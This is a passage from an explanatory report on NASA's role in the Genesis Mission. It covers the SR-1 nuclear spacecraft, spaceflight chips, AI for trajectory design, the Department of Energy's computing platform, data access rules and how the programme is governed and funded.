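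NASA announced SR-1 and the Moon base at the same event in March 2026, four months before the agency joined the Genesis Mission. NASA didn't mention the spacecraft in its July 22 release. SR-1 is not a product of the Genesis Mission, though it fits Isaacman's remark about propulsion.

| Feature | Plan |
|---|---|
| Launch | Late 2028 |
| Mass | About 12,000 kilograms |
| Electricity from the reactor | 20 kilowatts |
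| Electricity from the main body of the spacecraft | 48 kilowatts |
| Thruster type | 12-kilowatt Hall thruster, which uses a magnetic field to help ionise the gas |
| Cost | About $2.1 billion, without the helicopters |

The cost comes from a document sent to Congress. Payload's *NASA Puts $2B Price Tag on Nuclear Mars Mission* lists the yearly amounts for fiscal 2026 to 2029, which peak at $890 million in 2027.

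The reactor heats a gas that drives a turbine and generator, then cools and returns to the reactor. With 20 kilowatts instead of 25, the thrust in the earlier example would be about 0.8 newtons. In the sharply critical essay *Trying to understand Freedom*, Cegłowski (2026) gives the thrusters' combined thrust as just over one newton.

On November 24, NASA (2026) announced that it had completed a major review and "locked in" key elements of the spacecraft. Jspace News' *SR-1 Freedom review settles a shorter reactor boom* (2026) reports that the boom holding the reactor away from the rest of the craft will be shorter than in early drawings, because better shielding will let the reactor sit closer. Engineers have not yet settled the output of the nuclear power module, so the 20 kilowatts is still a target. They also have not decided how long the reactor will run or how many radiator panels it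 needs.

According to Jspace News, the reactor will run for only part of SR-1's mission. It will start after the spacecraft has left Earth orbit, run for a while and shut down. Solar arrays will then power the cruise to Mars, and the reactor will restart once the helicopters have left.

Solar power is a sensible choice for this trip. If the arrays supply 48 kilowatts near Earth, they would still supply about 21 at Mars, as much as the reactor, but less than 2 at Jupiter. A reactor's output doesn't fall with distance from the Sun, so SR-1 is mainly a test of equipment for later, longer journeys.

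The schedule looks very tight. In June, a member of a National Academies board told NASA that two years of development was more typical of a cubesat, a satellite often no bigger than a shoebox. Lori Glaze, the NASA official presenting the plan, agreed that it was "ambitious", Payload reported. Scientific American noted in the spring that the reactor had not been built.

NASA is saving time by reusing the Power and Propulsion Element, a solar-electric spacecraft made for the Gateway, a lunar space station that NASA has dropped. Steve Sinacore, who runs NASA's work on reactors for the lunar surface, told The Space Review that the reuse was "the only thing that makes this achievable".

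Earlier programmes give more reason for doubt. The United States has flown only one space reactor, SNAP-10A, in 1965. It stopped after 43 days because a nonnuclear part failed, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NASA announces plan for space nuclear propulsion by 2028*. The same article reports that NASA has spent more than $20 billion on over a dozen attempted flight programmes. One of the most recent efforts was DRACO, a nuclear thermal engine that NASA and the military research agency DARPA planned to fly by 2027. The Trump administration ended it in 2025.

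### What AI and DOE could add to a space reactor

NASA and DOE were already working together on reactors before July. DOE's Idaho National Laboratory is designing the reactor for SR-1. In January, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a memorandum of understanding with NASA on a reactor for the lunar surface by 2030. According to *NASA and DOE plan fission power plant on Moon by 2030* (Oxford, 2026), the agreement covers developing, fuelling and authorising the reactor and preparing it for launch.

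In April, OSTP added a wider plan. SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Releases Space Nuclear Initiative* reports that OSTP gave NASA 30 days to start a programme for a larger reactor. The programme is to have a lunar version ready for launch by 2030, with the option of a propulsion version. OSTP also told the Defense Department to aim for its own reactor in space by 2031, and to put any space nuclear money it has in the first year into NASA's effort.

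AI could help engineers with the many design choices that affect one another, such as the length of SR-1's boom. Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance:

(20 metres ÷ 14 metres)² ≈ 2

If engineers cut a 20-metre boom to 14 metres, the electronics would receive about twice the radiation. To offset this, the shield would have to block half of the radiation that would otherwise get through, and the added weight would use up some of the mass saved on the boom.

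Cooling involves a similar compromise. A generator that turns a quarter of the reactor's heat into electricity needs 80 kilowatts of heat to produce 20 of electricity, and must get rid of the other 60. In space, the panels can shed that heat only by radiating it, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of their temperature. Panels that run 10% hotter, measured from absolute zero, radiate 46% more heat, so they could be about a third smaller. But the turbine is less efficient when the cold side of its cycle is warmer, so the reactor has to produce more heat for the same amount of electricity.

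A surrogate model could estimate the results for thousands of combinations of boom, shield, reactor and radiator. To train it, DOE could supply reactor simulations and data on how materials behave under heat and radiation. DOE may also be able to adapt tools from its Genesis Mission challenge on building power reactors faster.

There are few real results to check such a model against, because the United States has run a reactor in space for only 43 days, 61 years ago. That mission, SNAP-10A, failed because of a fault in another part of the spacecraft, which even an excellent simulation of the reactor core would not have predicted.

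Slow calculation also doesn't seem to be the main reason earlier programmes failed. Sinacore blamed a mixture of management and technical problems. Myers (2025), a former aerospace executive, called the field "active but unfocused" in a report for Idaho National Laboratory. NASA's previous plan for a lunar reactor ran into financial and regulatory problems, including the question of who would protect the companies from liability. AI can do little about most of these problems.

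SR-1's designers have already made many of their main decisions, so tools developed under the Genesis Mission would probably be more useful for the lunar reactor or a later spacecraft.

### How radiation and temperature affect chips

A computer chip stores each bit of data as a tiny amount of electric charge or as the state of a few transistors. A fast particle from the Sun or from beyond the solar system can pass through the chip and leave a trail of loose charge, which may turn a 0 into a 1. The chip is undamaged, but the program now has a wrong number. Sometimes a particle opens an unwanted path for current, which can burn out the chip unless the power goes off quickly.

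Other damage builds up over years. Radiation traps charge in the chip's insulating layers, so transistors start to leak current or switch at the wrong voltage. It also knocks atoms out of place in the silicon.

Repeated heating and cooling can crack the joints between the chip, the solder and the circuit board, because they expand by different amounts as they warm. A hot chip also leaks more current, which heats it further. A fan can't cool the chip in a vacuum, so the heat has to travel through metal to a radiator.

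One common defence is to build three copies of a circuit and have them vote. If p is the chance that one copy gives a wrong answer, and the copies fail independently, then:

chance of a wrong vote ≈ 3 × p²

When p is one in 1,000, the vote goes wrong about three times in a million, which is more than 300 times less often than a single copy. Voting takes roughly three times the circuitry and power. It also fails if one particle upsets two neighbouring copies, or if all three have the same design fault.

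These precautions and years of testing are part of the reason spacecraft use old chips. *Hello Universe* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, explains that missions choose chips developed years ago because they are hardy and reliable.

### The new spaceflight processor

NASA wants to replace those chips with its High Performance Spaceflight Computing processor, a radiation-hardened chip that fits in the palm of a hand. In 2022, JPL chose Microchip Technology to manufacture it. *cFS 2026 Symposium Microchip Vendor* (Adams, 2026) describes a 64-bit, eight-core design that can run AI on the spacecraft.

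NASA and Microchip designed the chip to have up to 100 times the computing capacity of current spaceflight computers. JPL began testing it in February 2026 and reported in May that it was working as designed, with early signs of 500 times the performance of the hardened chips now in use. The 500 figure is uncertain because JPL does not name the comparison chip or the task, and a chip can be hundreds of times faster at one kind of calculation but have a much smaller advantage at another.

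In May, JPL expected several more months of radiation, heat, shock and performance tests, and NASA had not yet certified the chip for flight. Microchip had already sent samples to defence and aerospace companies. Like SR-1, this project began well before NASA joined the Genesis Mission.

A faster chip would let spacecraft run larger AI models, which matters most when they can't wait for instructions from Earth. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a lander that detects a boulder below it has to respond on its own. JPL is testing the chip on realistic landing scenarios from NASA missions, which require processing large amounts of sensor data.

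Engineers could also use AI to design a processor. They may not be able to include three copies of every circuit, so a model trained on simulated particle strikes could help them find the circuits where an error would do the most harm. In flight, another model could monitor temperatures and currents for signs that a chip is wearing out.

DOE could simulate how particles lose energy in the chip's materials, and some of its laboratories have accelerators that can fire particles at a real chip. Even if AI shortened the design work by a year, JPL would still have to spend months testing the finished chip under radiation, partly because small manufacturing flaws don't appear in the design files that an AI model would analyze.

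### How engineers calculate a flight path

A flight path, or trajectory, starts from Newton's laws. At each moment:

acceleration = pull of the Sun, planets and moons + thrust ÷ mass + small forces

The small forces include the pressure of sunlight and, close to a planet, drag from the upper atmosphere. No simple formula gives the spacecraft's position months later, so a computer calculates it in steps. It finds the acceleration, uses that to work out the speed and position a short time later, and repeats. To check the result, engineers can run the calculation again with smaller steps or different software. If the answer changes noticeably, the first steps were too large or one of the programs has an error.

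A computer can calculate a single flight path quickly, but finding a good one is slow because it has to start with a guess for when and how to fire the engine, calculate how far the spacecraft misses its target, adjust the guess and try again.

Electric propulsion is more efficient than chemical propulsion, but it makes flight calculations harder because there are more choices to make. A simple chemical flight might have two short burns, each described by a time and three numbers for its strength and direction, or eight numbers in all. An electric craft that thrusts for 300 days, in a new direction each day, needs two angles a day, or 600 numbers.

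Late design changes make the work even harder. If SR-1's power module produced 15 kilowatts instead of 20, the reactor-powered thrust would fall by a quarter, and engineers would have to recalculate the parts of the flight that rely on it. Sources also disagree on whether SR-1 will enter orbit around Mars. Cegłowski wrote in September that it would fly past the planet because its thrusters are too weak to slow it down in time. Payload and Jspace News both report that the helicopters will leave the spacecraft in Mars orbit. With one newton of thrust, the craft would take more than four months to slow by 1 kilometre per second.

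### When to trust a learned shortcut

A neural network trained on thousands of solved trajectories could suggest a good first guess for a new one. Suppose the computer takes one second to follow a path, and a search from a poor guess needs 5,000 attempts. A good guess might cut that to 200. For 10,000 combinations of launch and arrival dates:

poor guesses = 10,000 × 5,000 × 1 second ≈ 579 days

good guesses = 10,000 × 200 × 1 second ≈ 23 days

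A bad suggestion from the network can make the search take longer or fail, but it can't lead to a wrong path being accepted, because the search runs every attempt through the full equations. That makes trajectory design perhaps the most promising of the three technologies for AI.

Using the network's own prediction as the final answer would be dangerous. A spacecraft leaving for Mars travels at about 33 kilometres per second around the Sun. A prediction of that speed that was 99.9% accurate could be wrong by 33 metres per second:

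33 metres per second × 300 days ≈ 855,000 kilometres

This estimate is rough because gravity bends the path and can increase or reduce the error. But the estimated error is more than twice the distance from Earth to the Moon, even though 99.9% accuracy would be excellent for most AI models.

The full equations can also give wrong results if their inputs are wrong. If a thruster is 1% weaker than expected, the spacecraft will end up about 60 metres per second short of a planned velocity change of 6 kilometres per second. So engineers also run thousands of simulations with small random errors in thrust, timing and position, to see whether the spacecraft would have enough propellant to correct them. During the flight, they use radio signals to measure its position.

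DOE's supercomputers would suit those thousands of cases because each processor can work on a different one. They would help much less with a single trajectory, since the computer has to finish each step before it can calculate the next.

Faster flight calculations could also help satellites avoid collisions in crowded orbits, which the official entry lists as a concern. With 30,000 objects in orbit, there are about 450 million possible pairs. Software has to rule out most of them quickly so that engineers can study the dangerous ones. If an AI model did the sorting, its mistakes would matter more than in a search for routes to Mars, where wrongly rejecting a good route only means a missed opportunity. A dangerous pair wrongly marked as safe would get no further check, and the satellites might collide. NASA could reduce that risk by using simple physics to rule out pairs that can never meet,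 and AI only to decide which of the remaining pairs to study first.

AI is harder to use for landings because its suggestions also take a long time to check. The full equations include the flow of air and engine exhaust around the craft, and NASA's simulation of 35 seconds of a Mars descent took two weeks on the Frontier supercomputer. A lander has to act within a fraction of a second, so it could not check each suggestion that way, even with a chip 100 times faster than today's. Engineers would have to do most of the checking before launch. In flight, a simpler program could reject any command outside safe limits and switch to a conventional controller.

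## How NASA's data and problems would run on the Department of Energy's platform

NASA's Mars landing team spent about a year setting up the connection between its flight software and the supercomputer at Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy is building the American Science and Security Platform partly to spare researchers that kind of work. In slides from March 2026, it described the goal as making "complex infrastructure simple for users". By early December one new supercomputer was running, but much of the platform was unfinished, and neither agency had published a plan for adding NASA's data.

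### What the platform has to provide

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register, requires the platform to provide six things as far as practicable. The NASA examples below are guesses based on the agency's two challenges.

| What the order requires | What NASA might do with it |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers and secure cloud computing | Train a model on solar images |
| AI frameworks, including agents | Check a long list of possible planets |
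| Predictive models, simulations and design tools | Compare layouts for a reactor and its radiators |
| Foundation models for particular sciences | Adapt an existing model instead of training a new one |
| Secure access to public, government and company data | Combine NASA's measurements with DOE's simulations |
| Tools for automated experiments and manufacturing | Make and test samples of a new heat shield material |

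DOE had 90 days to identify computers, storage and networks for the programme. It had 120 days, until March 24, 2026, to choose the first datasets and models and to plan how to add data from other agencies.

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, calls the order a redirection of existing investments because it directs DOE to identify computers, not buy them. The timing of Lux, the first new machine, partly supports this view. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Lux, DOE announced it on October 27, 2025, four weeks before Trump created the Genesis Mission.

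### The new supercomputers

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 from AMD | Live by November 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 from Nvidia | Starting up in May 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 from Nvidia | Planned |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD | Due in 2028 |

Lux is the only one of the four that DOE has clearly put into service. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported on November 20 that it was live. DOE's fact sheet for the programme's first anniversary, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), presents the arrival of Lux "in less than a year" as a major milestone. Lux was late by the original schedule, though, as the Oak Ridge laboratory (ORNL) had planned to deploy it in early 2026. In July, StorageReview reported that funded projects would start using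 it in October.

For high-precision simulation, Lux has a peak speed of 317 petaflops, about 16 times that of Athena, NASA's most powerful machine, but only 15% of Frontier's. For the low-precision arithmetic used in AI training, OLCF lists Lux at 20,000 petaflops. Lux would therefore be much better suited to training a new AI model of the Sun than to running another simulation of a Mars landing.

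Half of its time goes to the Genesis Mission, and the rest is for paying partners and AMD's own development work. OLCF counts the time in node-hours, where a node is a group of eight AI chips. If DOE divided a year's Genesis share equally among the programme's 297 projects:

1,750,000 node-hours ÷ 297 ≈ 5,900 node-hours each

That would run 128 chips for about 15 days. NASA and IBM used 128 older, slower chips for the initial training of Surya, their model of the Sun. Some projects won't need Lux, which leaves more for the others, but a NASA team would be competing with projects that already have awards. The team could in principle buy time on the other half of the machine. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run about 40 nodes continuously.

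The status of Equinox is less certain. Nvidia's blog post *Energy Secretary and NVIDIA Exec Detail 'Genesis Mission'* described it as "already coming online" in May 2026. But DOE still referred to a single deployed machine, its "first", in the November fact sheet, so Equinox probably did not enter full service before Lux.

Nvidia's post gives Solstice a speed of 5,000 exaflops. This almost certainly refers to low-precision AI arithmetic, since El Capitan, DOE's fastest existing machine, peaks at 2.8 exaflops in high precision. If Lux's figure uses the same precision as Solstice's, Solstice would be about 125 times faster than Lux by this measure.

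DOE plans to have Discovery ready in 2028 for AI and other scientific work, according to TechInformed. It might suit NASA's engineering challenge well, but it will arrive too late to help design SR-1 Freedom or the crew landers that NASA wants to use that year.

### Logging in

DOE first showed the platform's software in a video at the July summit. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the video played after several delays and false starts, and that some audience members were a little disappointed not to see a live demonstration.

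The main feature shown in the video was single sign-on, which lets researchers log in with an account from their own institution and reach resources at several laboratories. Gina Tourassi, who oversees computing at Oak Ridge, said this had been an administrative problem as well as a technical one. This is plausible, because each laboratory has to trust other institutions to verify their users' identities.

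Once logged in, researchers can choose an AI model through the Model Access Gateway and use it without a separate purchase. The platform is also meant to offer agents that run simulations, datasets from the national laboratories, and a way for teams to connect their own tools.

DOE promised the 278 teams it selected in July access to its platform. Since then, more than 450 people have attended a hackathon to adapt their research to it, which suggests at least part of the platform is usable. DOE calls their results "a strong starting point".

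It is unclear whether the Department of Energy (DOE) met the order's August 21 deadline for trying to demonstrate the platform on one of the challenges. A video of a login page and a menu of models would not be enough, and in September DOE still wrote on its main programme page that it "is building" the platform. The order also requires a yearly report on what the platform can do. The first was due to the President on November 24, but DOE does not have to publish it.

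### The American Science Cloud and the shared models

The American Science Cloud is meant to connect the other parts of the platform. It is supposed to give researchers a catalogue of data, move files between laboratories, and assign computing time. It uses DOE's own supercomputers as well as commercial cloud services. Zhang reports that Gil talks of an "Internet of Science", which describes the idea fairly well.

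According to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), the December 2025 awards were meant to start construction of the platform. By March the cloud had 17 initial infrastructure partners, sixteen at DOE laboratories and one at the company General Atomics. NASA had not yet joined. One partner, the particle physics laboratory Fermilab, is supplying petabytes of storage and tools for reaching the data, using a system built on thousands of hard drives (Fermilab, 2026). Fermilab's experience should be useful for NASA's archive, but at 150 petabytes the archive is larger than the storage Fermilab is supplying.

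A second group, the Transformational AI Models Consortium, makes software that different scientific teams can reuse. Its work includes preparing data, testing models and coordinating agents. By March ten projects had begun, on subjects such as fusion, the power grid and magnets.

In August the Department of Energy launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative. The department says it releases models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, to encourage scientists to build on shared infrastructure. This matters for NASA because a scientist may need to repeat an analysis ten years later. Scientists who keep a downloaded copy can use the same model again, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers.

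Companies are supplying much of the rest. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among 11 partners that have promised AI tools and computing credits. These credits let researchers use a company's computers or models up to a certain value. They don't pay for cleaning old spacecraft data, which NASA needs at least as much.

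### Following one dataset through the platform

Suppose NASA wants to train a new version of Surya on the platform. The existing training data make a good test case because they come from one spacecraft and NASA and IBM have already prepared them. No source documents the whole route, so the last column of the table shows which parts are inferences.

| Step | What would probably happen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
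| Selection | NASA and DOE choose images that suit the question | The order tells agencies to identify useful data. The choice of solar images is an inference. |
| Cleaning | NASA corrects the images and records each change | The order asks for standardised data with a record of their origin. NASA's role is an inference. |
| Transfer or remote access | Oak Ridge receives a copy, or its software reads the images from NASA's servers | DOE lists moving data as a service. The link to NASA is an inference. |
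| Training | Lux trains the model | Lux is open to Genesis Mission projects. A NASA project on it is an inference. |
| Checking | NASA scientists test the model on images it has never seen | Inference |
| Return | NASA receives the model, its test results and a list of faults in the data | Inference |

Cleaning the data would probably take the most human effort. NASA's specialists know when a camera lost sensitivity or a software update changed the images, but DOE's computer scientists usually don't. If NASA later discovered a calibration error in the images from 2014, it could use the record of changes to work out which models had been trained on them.

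Training might go more smoothly than it did last time, when slow data loading left the chips idle during part of Surya's training. Each node of Lux has more than 24 terabytes of fast storage:

16 nodes × 24 terabytes = 384 terabytes

Sixteen nodes, with 128 chips in total, could store the entire 257-terabyte dataset on their own drives, so the chips would not have to wait for data from a distant archive.

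NASA should set aside the test images before any training. If an agent can search the whole archive for useful examples, it may accidentally train the model on the test images, which would inflate the model's scores. The models consortium has a team that evaluates models, but NASA would still need solar physicists to decide whether a predicted flare looks realistic.

Returning the results is easy by comparison. Surya's 366 million parameters take up about 1.5 gigabytes at four bytes each, less than many films. The list of faults may be more valuable to other scientists than the model. If someone at Oak Ridge corrects an error and NASA isn't told, the two agencies will have different versions of the same observations.

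### Why NASA should not simply copy everything

Moving the whole archive to DOE would be slow but not impossible. A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, and a fast research link might carry 100 gigabits, or 10¹¹ bits, every second:

150 × 8 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹¹ = 12,000,000 seconds ≈ 139 days

This assumes that the link is always full and carries nothing else. At half that rate, the transfer would take about nine months. NASA's Earth science archive was also growing by 160 terabytes a day in 2025, and sending that new data would fill the link for about three and a half hours of every day. Including the new data, the transfer would take about 163 days at full speed.

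Oak Ridge's Orion file system can hold more than 600 petabytes, so NASA's archive would fill about a quarter of it. Other projects need that space, and NASA would have to update the copy whenever it recalibrated an old instrument. For a programme meant to run for a decade, the continuing need for storage and updates is a stronger argument against copying everything than a wait of a few months.

Most projects need only a small part of the archive anyway.

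| Data | Volume | Time on a full 100-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|
| The 99.6 million Hubble pictures searched for anomalies | about 9 terabytes | 12 minutes |
| Surya's training data | 257 terabytes | 5.7 hours |
| All heliophysics data in 2024 | 3.2 petabytes | 3 days |
| All astrophysics data in 2024 | 15.7 petabytes | 15 days |
| All Earth science data in 2024 | 127.7 petabytes | 118 days |

The Hubble figure assumes four bytes for each pixel.

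The alternative is to send the model to the data. The Surya model is 1.5 gigabytes and would cross the same link in about an eighth of a second. NASA's own computers could then run the model on every image and send only the interesting ones to DOE for closer study. NASA also keeps some of its data in the commercial cloud, and DOE could perhaps rent computing power there, though neither agency has announced such an arrangement.

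Computing where the data is stored works better for using a finished model than for training one, since training requires many passes through the data on many fast chips. A sensible division would be for NASA to search and filter its archive in place, and for DOE to train large models on selected copies. This would be hard for Earth science, because a model trained on the full record would need a dataset too large to move easily, and most of the computers that could train it are elsewhere.

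### What NASA can learn from the veterans' health records

The Department of Veterans Affairs, a DOE partner since 2016, already keeps copies of its health records at DOE's Oak Ridge laboratory. The partnership has produced more than 50 scientific publications, which shows that a DOE laboratory can hold another agency's data for years while researchers use it.

The number of publications doesn't measure how much patients have benefited. In July, ten years into the partnership, the White House said the VA "will" combine health records with genetic data from its Million Veteran Program and train AI models to detect disease earlier, so this was still an aim. NASA might likewise publish many papers from its archive before any of them changed how it forecasts solar storms.

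The VA's health records are private, so researchers need a closed system in which they can study the records without removing them. Images of galaxies don't need most of these restrictions. However, the VA can connect a blood test to a genome because both belong to the same patient, while NASA's data has no equivalent of a patient number, so astronomers have to match objects by their position in the sky.

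The health records are a closer precedent for NASA's engineering data, which can include designs the agency is not free to share. A new computer may also not be open to every user. For example, OLCF does not yet allow protected health information on Lux, although researchers can already analyse the veterans' records on Frontier.

### Who may use the platform

Much of NASA's science data is public, so DOE's researchers can use it without special permission. Getting the results to the public may be harder. The order requires "the highest standards of vetting" for everyone seeking access to the platform. An astronomer at a small foreign university can download TESS data from NASA today, but might not get an account to use a cleaned version of the same data at Oak Ridge. NASA could avoid this by also publishing the cleaned data and finished models in its own archives.

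The order also requires uniform rules for people outside the federal government on cybersecurity and on access to data, models and computers. These rules must cover classified information, privacy and exports, but the order leaves the details to DOE. In March, a group of experts from across the department was still working on the cybersecurity and vetting plan. Single sign-on solves only part of the problem because it confirms a person's identity without determining what they may see.

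US export controls restrict the sharing of some technology with foreign citizens, even inside the United States. OLCF allows export-controlled data on Lux, but not yet data covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are stricter rules for military technology and some rockets and spacecraft. OLCF plans to add the necessary protection, but until then NASA will have to check which rules apply to each set of engineering data and keep ITAR data off Lux. The Mars landing team had to do much the same with its flight software.

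AI makes these boundaries harder to enforce. An agent allowed to read both public test results and restricted engine designs could include a restricted detail in a summary meant for everyone, and a model trained on the designs might later reproduce part of one. The safest approach would be to give agents no more access than the least trusted reader of their work, but then they couldn't make some of the connections NASA hopes for. DOE evidently considers the wider problem unsolved, since its March call for proposals listed cybersecurity for AI-driven research as a topic.

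### Who owns the results

The order also leaves ownership unsettled. It requires the Secretary of Energy to write clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use, including for inventions that come from AI-directed experiments. In March, the models consortium was responsible for drafting standard language for simple agreements between companies and laboratories.

NASA's engineering challenge could easily produce a dispute over the rights to a design. For example, a company's AI model might run on a DOE computer, learn from NASA's test data and propose a lighter radiator, which a university team then improves. If the four contributors hadn't agreed on the rights beforehand, NASA might have to negotiate before it could give the design to another contractor, and the negotiations could take more time than the AI had saved.

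Company involvement makes this a practical concern. Wilkinson reports that large teams needed a private partner to apply for DOE's March funding, and that companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and nonprofits among the participants in the first 278 awards. Lockwood objects that applicants needed legally binding letters of commitment from their partners, where earlier calls had asked only for letters of support, and that it is unclear what the companies gain. They may gain rights to the results, so NASA has good reason to read the terms closely before it supplies data.

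Lockwood also complains that the order's six priority fields implicitly neglect basic science. NASA's data challenge partly corrects this, because searching old telescope images for unknown objects has little immediate commercial value.

The Institute for Law & AI has urged the government to use the order to modernise its oversight of research that could also do harm. Its commentary covers the whole programme, and biotechnology is the obvious worry, but some of NASA's work raises the same concern. Software that guides a heavy lander through an atmosphere to a precise spot could also help someone guide a missile. NASA and DOE would have to decide whether to publish such software before putting it on a platform designed for sharing.

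## Who directs the work and who pays for it

President Trump divided the leadership of the Genesis Mission between the Secretary of Energy and his science adviser. As a result, if NASA wanted to publish a piece of landing software and the Department of Energy objected, neither agency could overrule the other. They would have to agree or take the dispute to the White House.

Because of this division, descriptions of the programme differ, though each fits part of the order. NASA names OSTP as the leader. The White House described the programme in its release as "led by the White House", while the Department of Energy described it in the official list of challenges as "coordinated by" OSTP. Reporters often call it DOE-led, including those at FedScoop and MeriTalk, another government technology news site.

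### How the order divides the job

The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also directs OSTP. Under the order, as published in the Federal Register, he provides "general leadership" and works with the agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body for coordinating research. The Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, carries out the programme "within DOE". The order let him appoint a senior official to run it day to day, and Gil now has that job.

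| Decision | Who makes it under the order |
|---|---|
| Guidance to all the agencies | The science adviser |
| How DOE's own resources serve the programme | The Secretary of Energy |
| How the platform works and who may use it | The Secretary of Energy |
| The first list of challenges | The Secretary of Energy |
| Additions that other agencies propose | The science adviser, working with the agencies |
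| The yearly update of the list | The Secretary of Energy, after consulting the science adviser and the council |
| Joint funding competitions | The science adviser brings the agencies together to launch them |
| What each agency spends | The agency, within the law and its budget |

NASA's challenges entered through the part of the process that the White House runs. Ethan Klein, a senior OSTP official, told reporters at the summit that the expansion had been in development for "a number of months". *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, which the think tank IFP published before DOE announced its first project selections, says that challenges linked to NASA datasets were already under consideration.

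The White House influences NASA most strongly through the budget. On July 21, the day before the summit, Kratsios published a report on science policy, and he and budget director Russ Vought issued a memorandum on research priorities. Research agencies had 90 days, until about October 19, to submit a plan for carrying it out, according to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases “Science: A New Golden Age” Report* (2026). Their budget requests for fiscal 2028 must also follow the guidance.

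The White House's *Fiscal Year 2028 R&D Priorities Memorandum* (2026) tells agencies to favour the physical sciences, including space science, "within budget guidance levels". That could help NASA's scientists compete with other fields for money, but it doesn't increase the total budget.

### What DOE can require of NASA

DOE has no power over NASA's money, so Energy Secretary Chris Wright can't move funds out of NASA's accounts or tell NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman to spend them. Trump's order leaves each agency and its head with the authority the law gives them, and everything in it depends on Congress providing the funds.

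DOE's position on data is only slightly stronger. The order told Wright to plan how the platform would take in other agencies' datasets, but the science adviser has to work out the process and resources with those agencies, and only for data that are "appropriate and available". NASA could refuse to hand over restricted engineering records. It has less control over its public science data, which DOE can download like anyone else.

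NASA's employees stay under NASA's management. The order provides for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships that would place people at DOE laboratories and other federal research centres to learn AI methods, but only if Congress funds them. A NASA engineer who wanted to use the platform would have to pass DOE's vetting.

The one real obligation on agencies is to use the platform for research on the challenges. It applies only as far as the law, an agency's budget and its own mission allow, so NASA could probably justify doing almost any project on its own computers.

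In practice, DOE's influence comes from owning the computers. It decides who gets computing time and sets the security rules, and NASA has to accept those terms to use them. NASA also has some bargaining power, because DOE can't make progress on either space challenge without NASA's data and engineers. The arrangement should work well while both agencies want it, but if one loses interest, the other can do little except complain to Kratsios.

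The Department of Energy (DOE) also set up its internal structure before NASA became involved. Its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026), an April fact sheet, describes teams drawn from DOE's offices and its nuclear security agency, with shared governance, common standards and a national schedule of milestones. NASA would need a place in those teams, or a parallel structure of its own, before anyone could hold it to a milestone.

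### How NASA's role differs from those of two other agencies

The National Science Foundation (NSF) mostly pays other people to do research, so it can easily join a programme like this one by offering funding through a competition. At the summit it announced support for 20 automated laboratories that researchers can program remotely, along with centres for scientific data systems. It also opened a competition for datasets that AI models can use, with proposals due by November 4.

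The Department of War has a much larger yearly budget and its own uses for the results. Its main project is the Digital Biosecurity Forge, a computing system it is developing with DOE's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

NASA has announced nothing comparable to NSF's grant competition, though it awards research grants and could run a similar one. It brings data, research problems and expertise, which could turn out to be more useful than a competition, but nobody outside the agency can yet apply for anything or see a project under way.

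NASA also depends more on DOE than NSF or the Department of War does. The White House release lists NSF in four challenges and the Department of War in six, usually with several other agencies. NASA has two challenges, and DOE is its only partner in each. If DOE prioritized fusion or the power grid for a year, the Department of War could continue with its own money and other partners, while NASA might have to wait.

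### How DOE chooses projects

Choosing a challenge doesn't create a project. Research teams have to compete for money to work on some part of it.

DOE has run the main competition so far. Its March call covered 21 topics. IFP notes that these only partly matched the 26 challenges at the time. Teams seeking the larger awards had to include a national laboratory, a company, and a university or other nonprofit, any of which could lead.

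The results are in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

| Type of organisation | Projects led | Organisations taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| DOE laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 278 | 342 |

Universities lead 60% of the projects and companies lead only 7%, so most of the companies take part as partners. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

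DOE says it chose the projects by merit review, in which specialists normally score each proposal against published criteria. Selection didn't guarantee payment, because DOE still had to negotiate terms with each team and reserved the right to withdraw for any reason.

DOE's July announcement does not mention NASA, but a NASA centre could be one of the 14 "other" organisations that DOE did not name. Any NASA staff involved would be working on topics that DOE set before NASA's challenges existed.

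In October, the Department of Energy (DOE) added 12 large awards worth $159 million, about $13 million each, and six small ones. The 278 earlier awards and these 18 make 296, one fewer than DOE's total of 297, and DOE hasn't explained the difference. One of the large awards is close to NASA's interests: AXESS, led by Fermilab, will use AI to design chips for space, high radiation and extreme cold.

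AXESS overlaps with NASA's space systems challenge, which also includes processors for extreme environments. However, DOE's summary of AXESS mentions no role for NASA, and particle physicists need radiation-resistant chips for their own detectors. NASA might become a customer for the method without having taken part in the project.

Neither NASA's release nor the Department of Energy page for the space systems challenge mentions a call for proposals. Either agency could issue one, or they could issue one jointly, since the order provides for joint competitions.

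The rules for choosing projects may change before then. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports on a proposed regulation that would let political appointees, not peer reviewers, decide which research proposals receive federal money. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, have criticised it. Kratsios defended it in July, saying that too few applicants propose groundbreaking ideas and that NSF awards would still depend on merit. The change could help or hurt a proposal to search old telescope data, since an appointee might like the discoveries it promises or might see little use in another catalogue of variable stars.

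### What the "more than $5 billion" consists of

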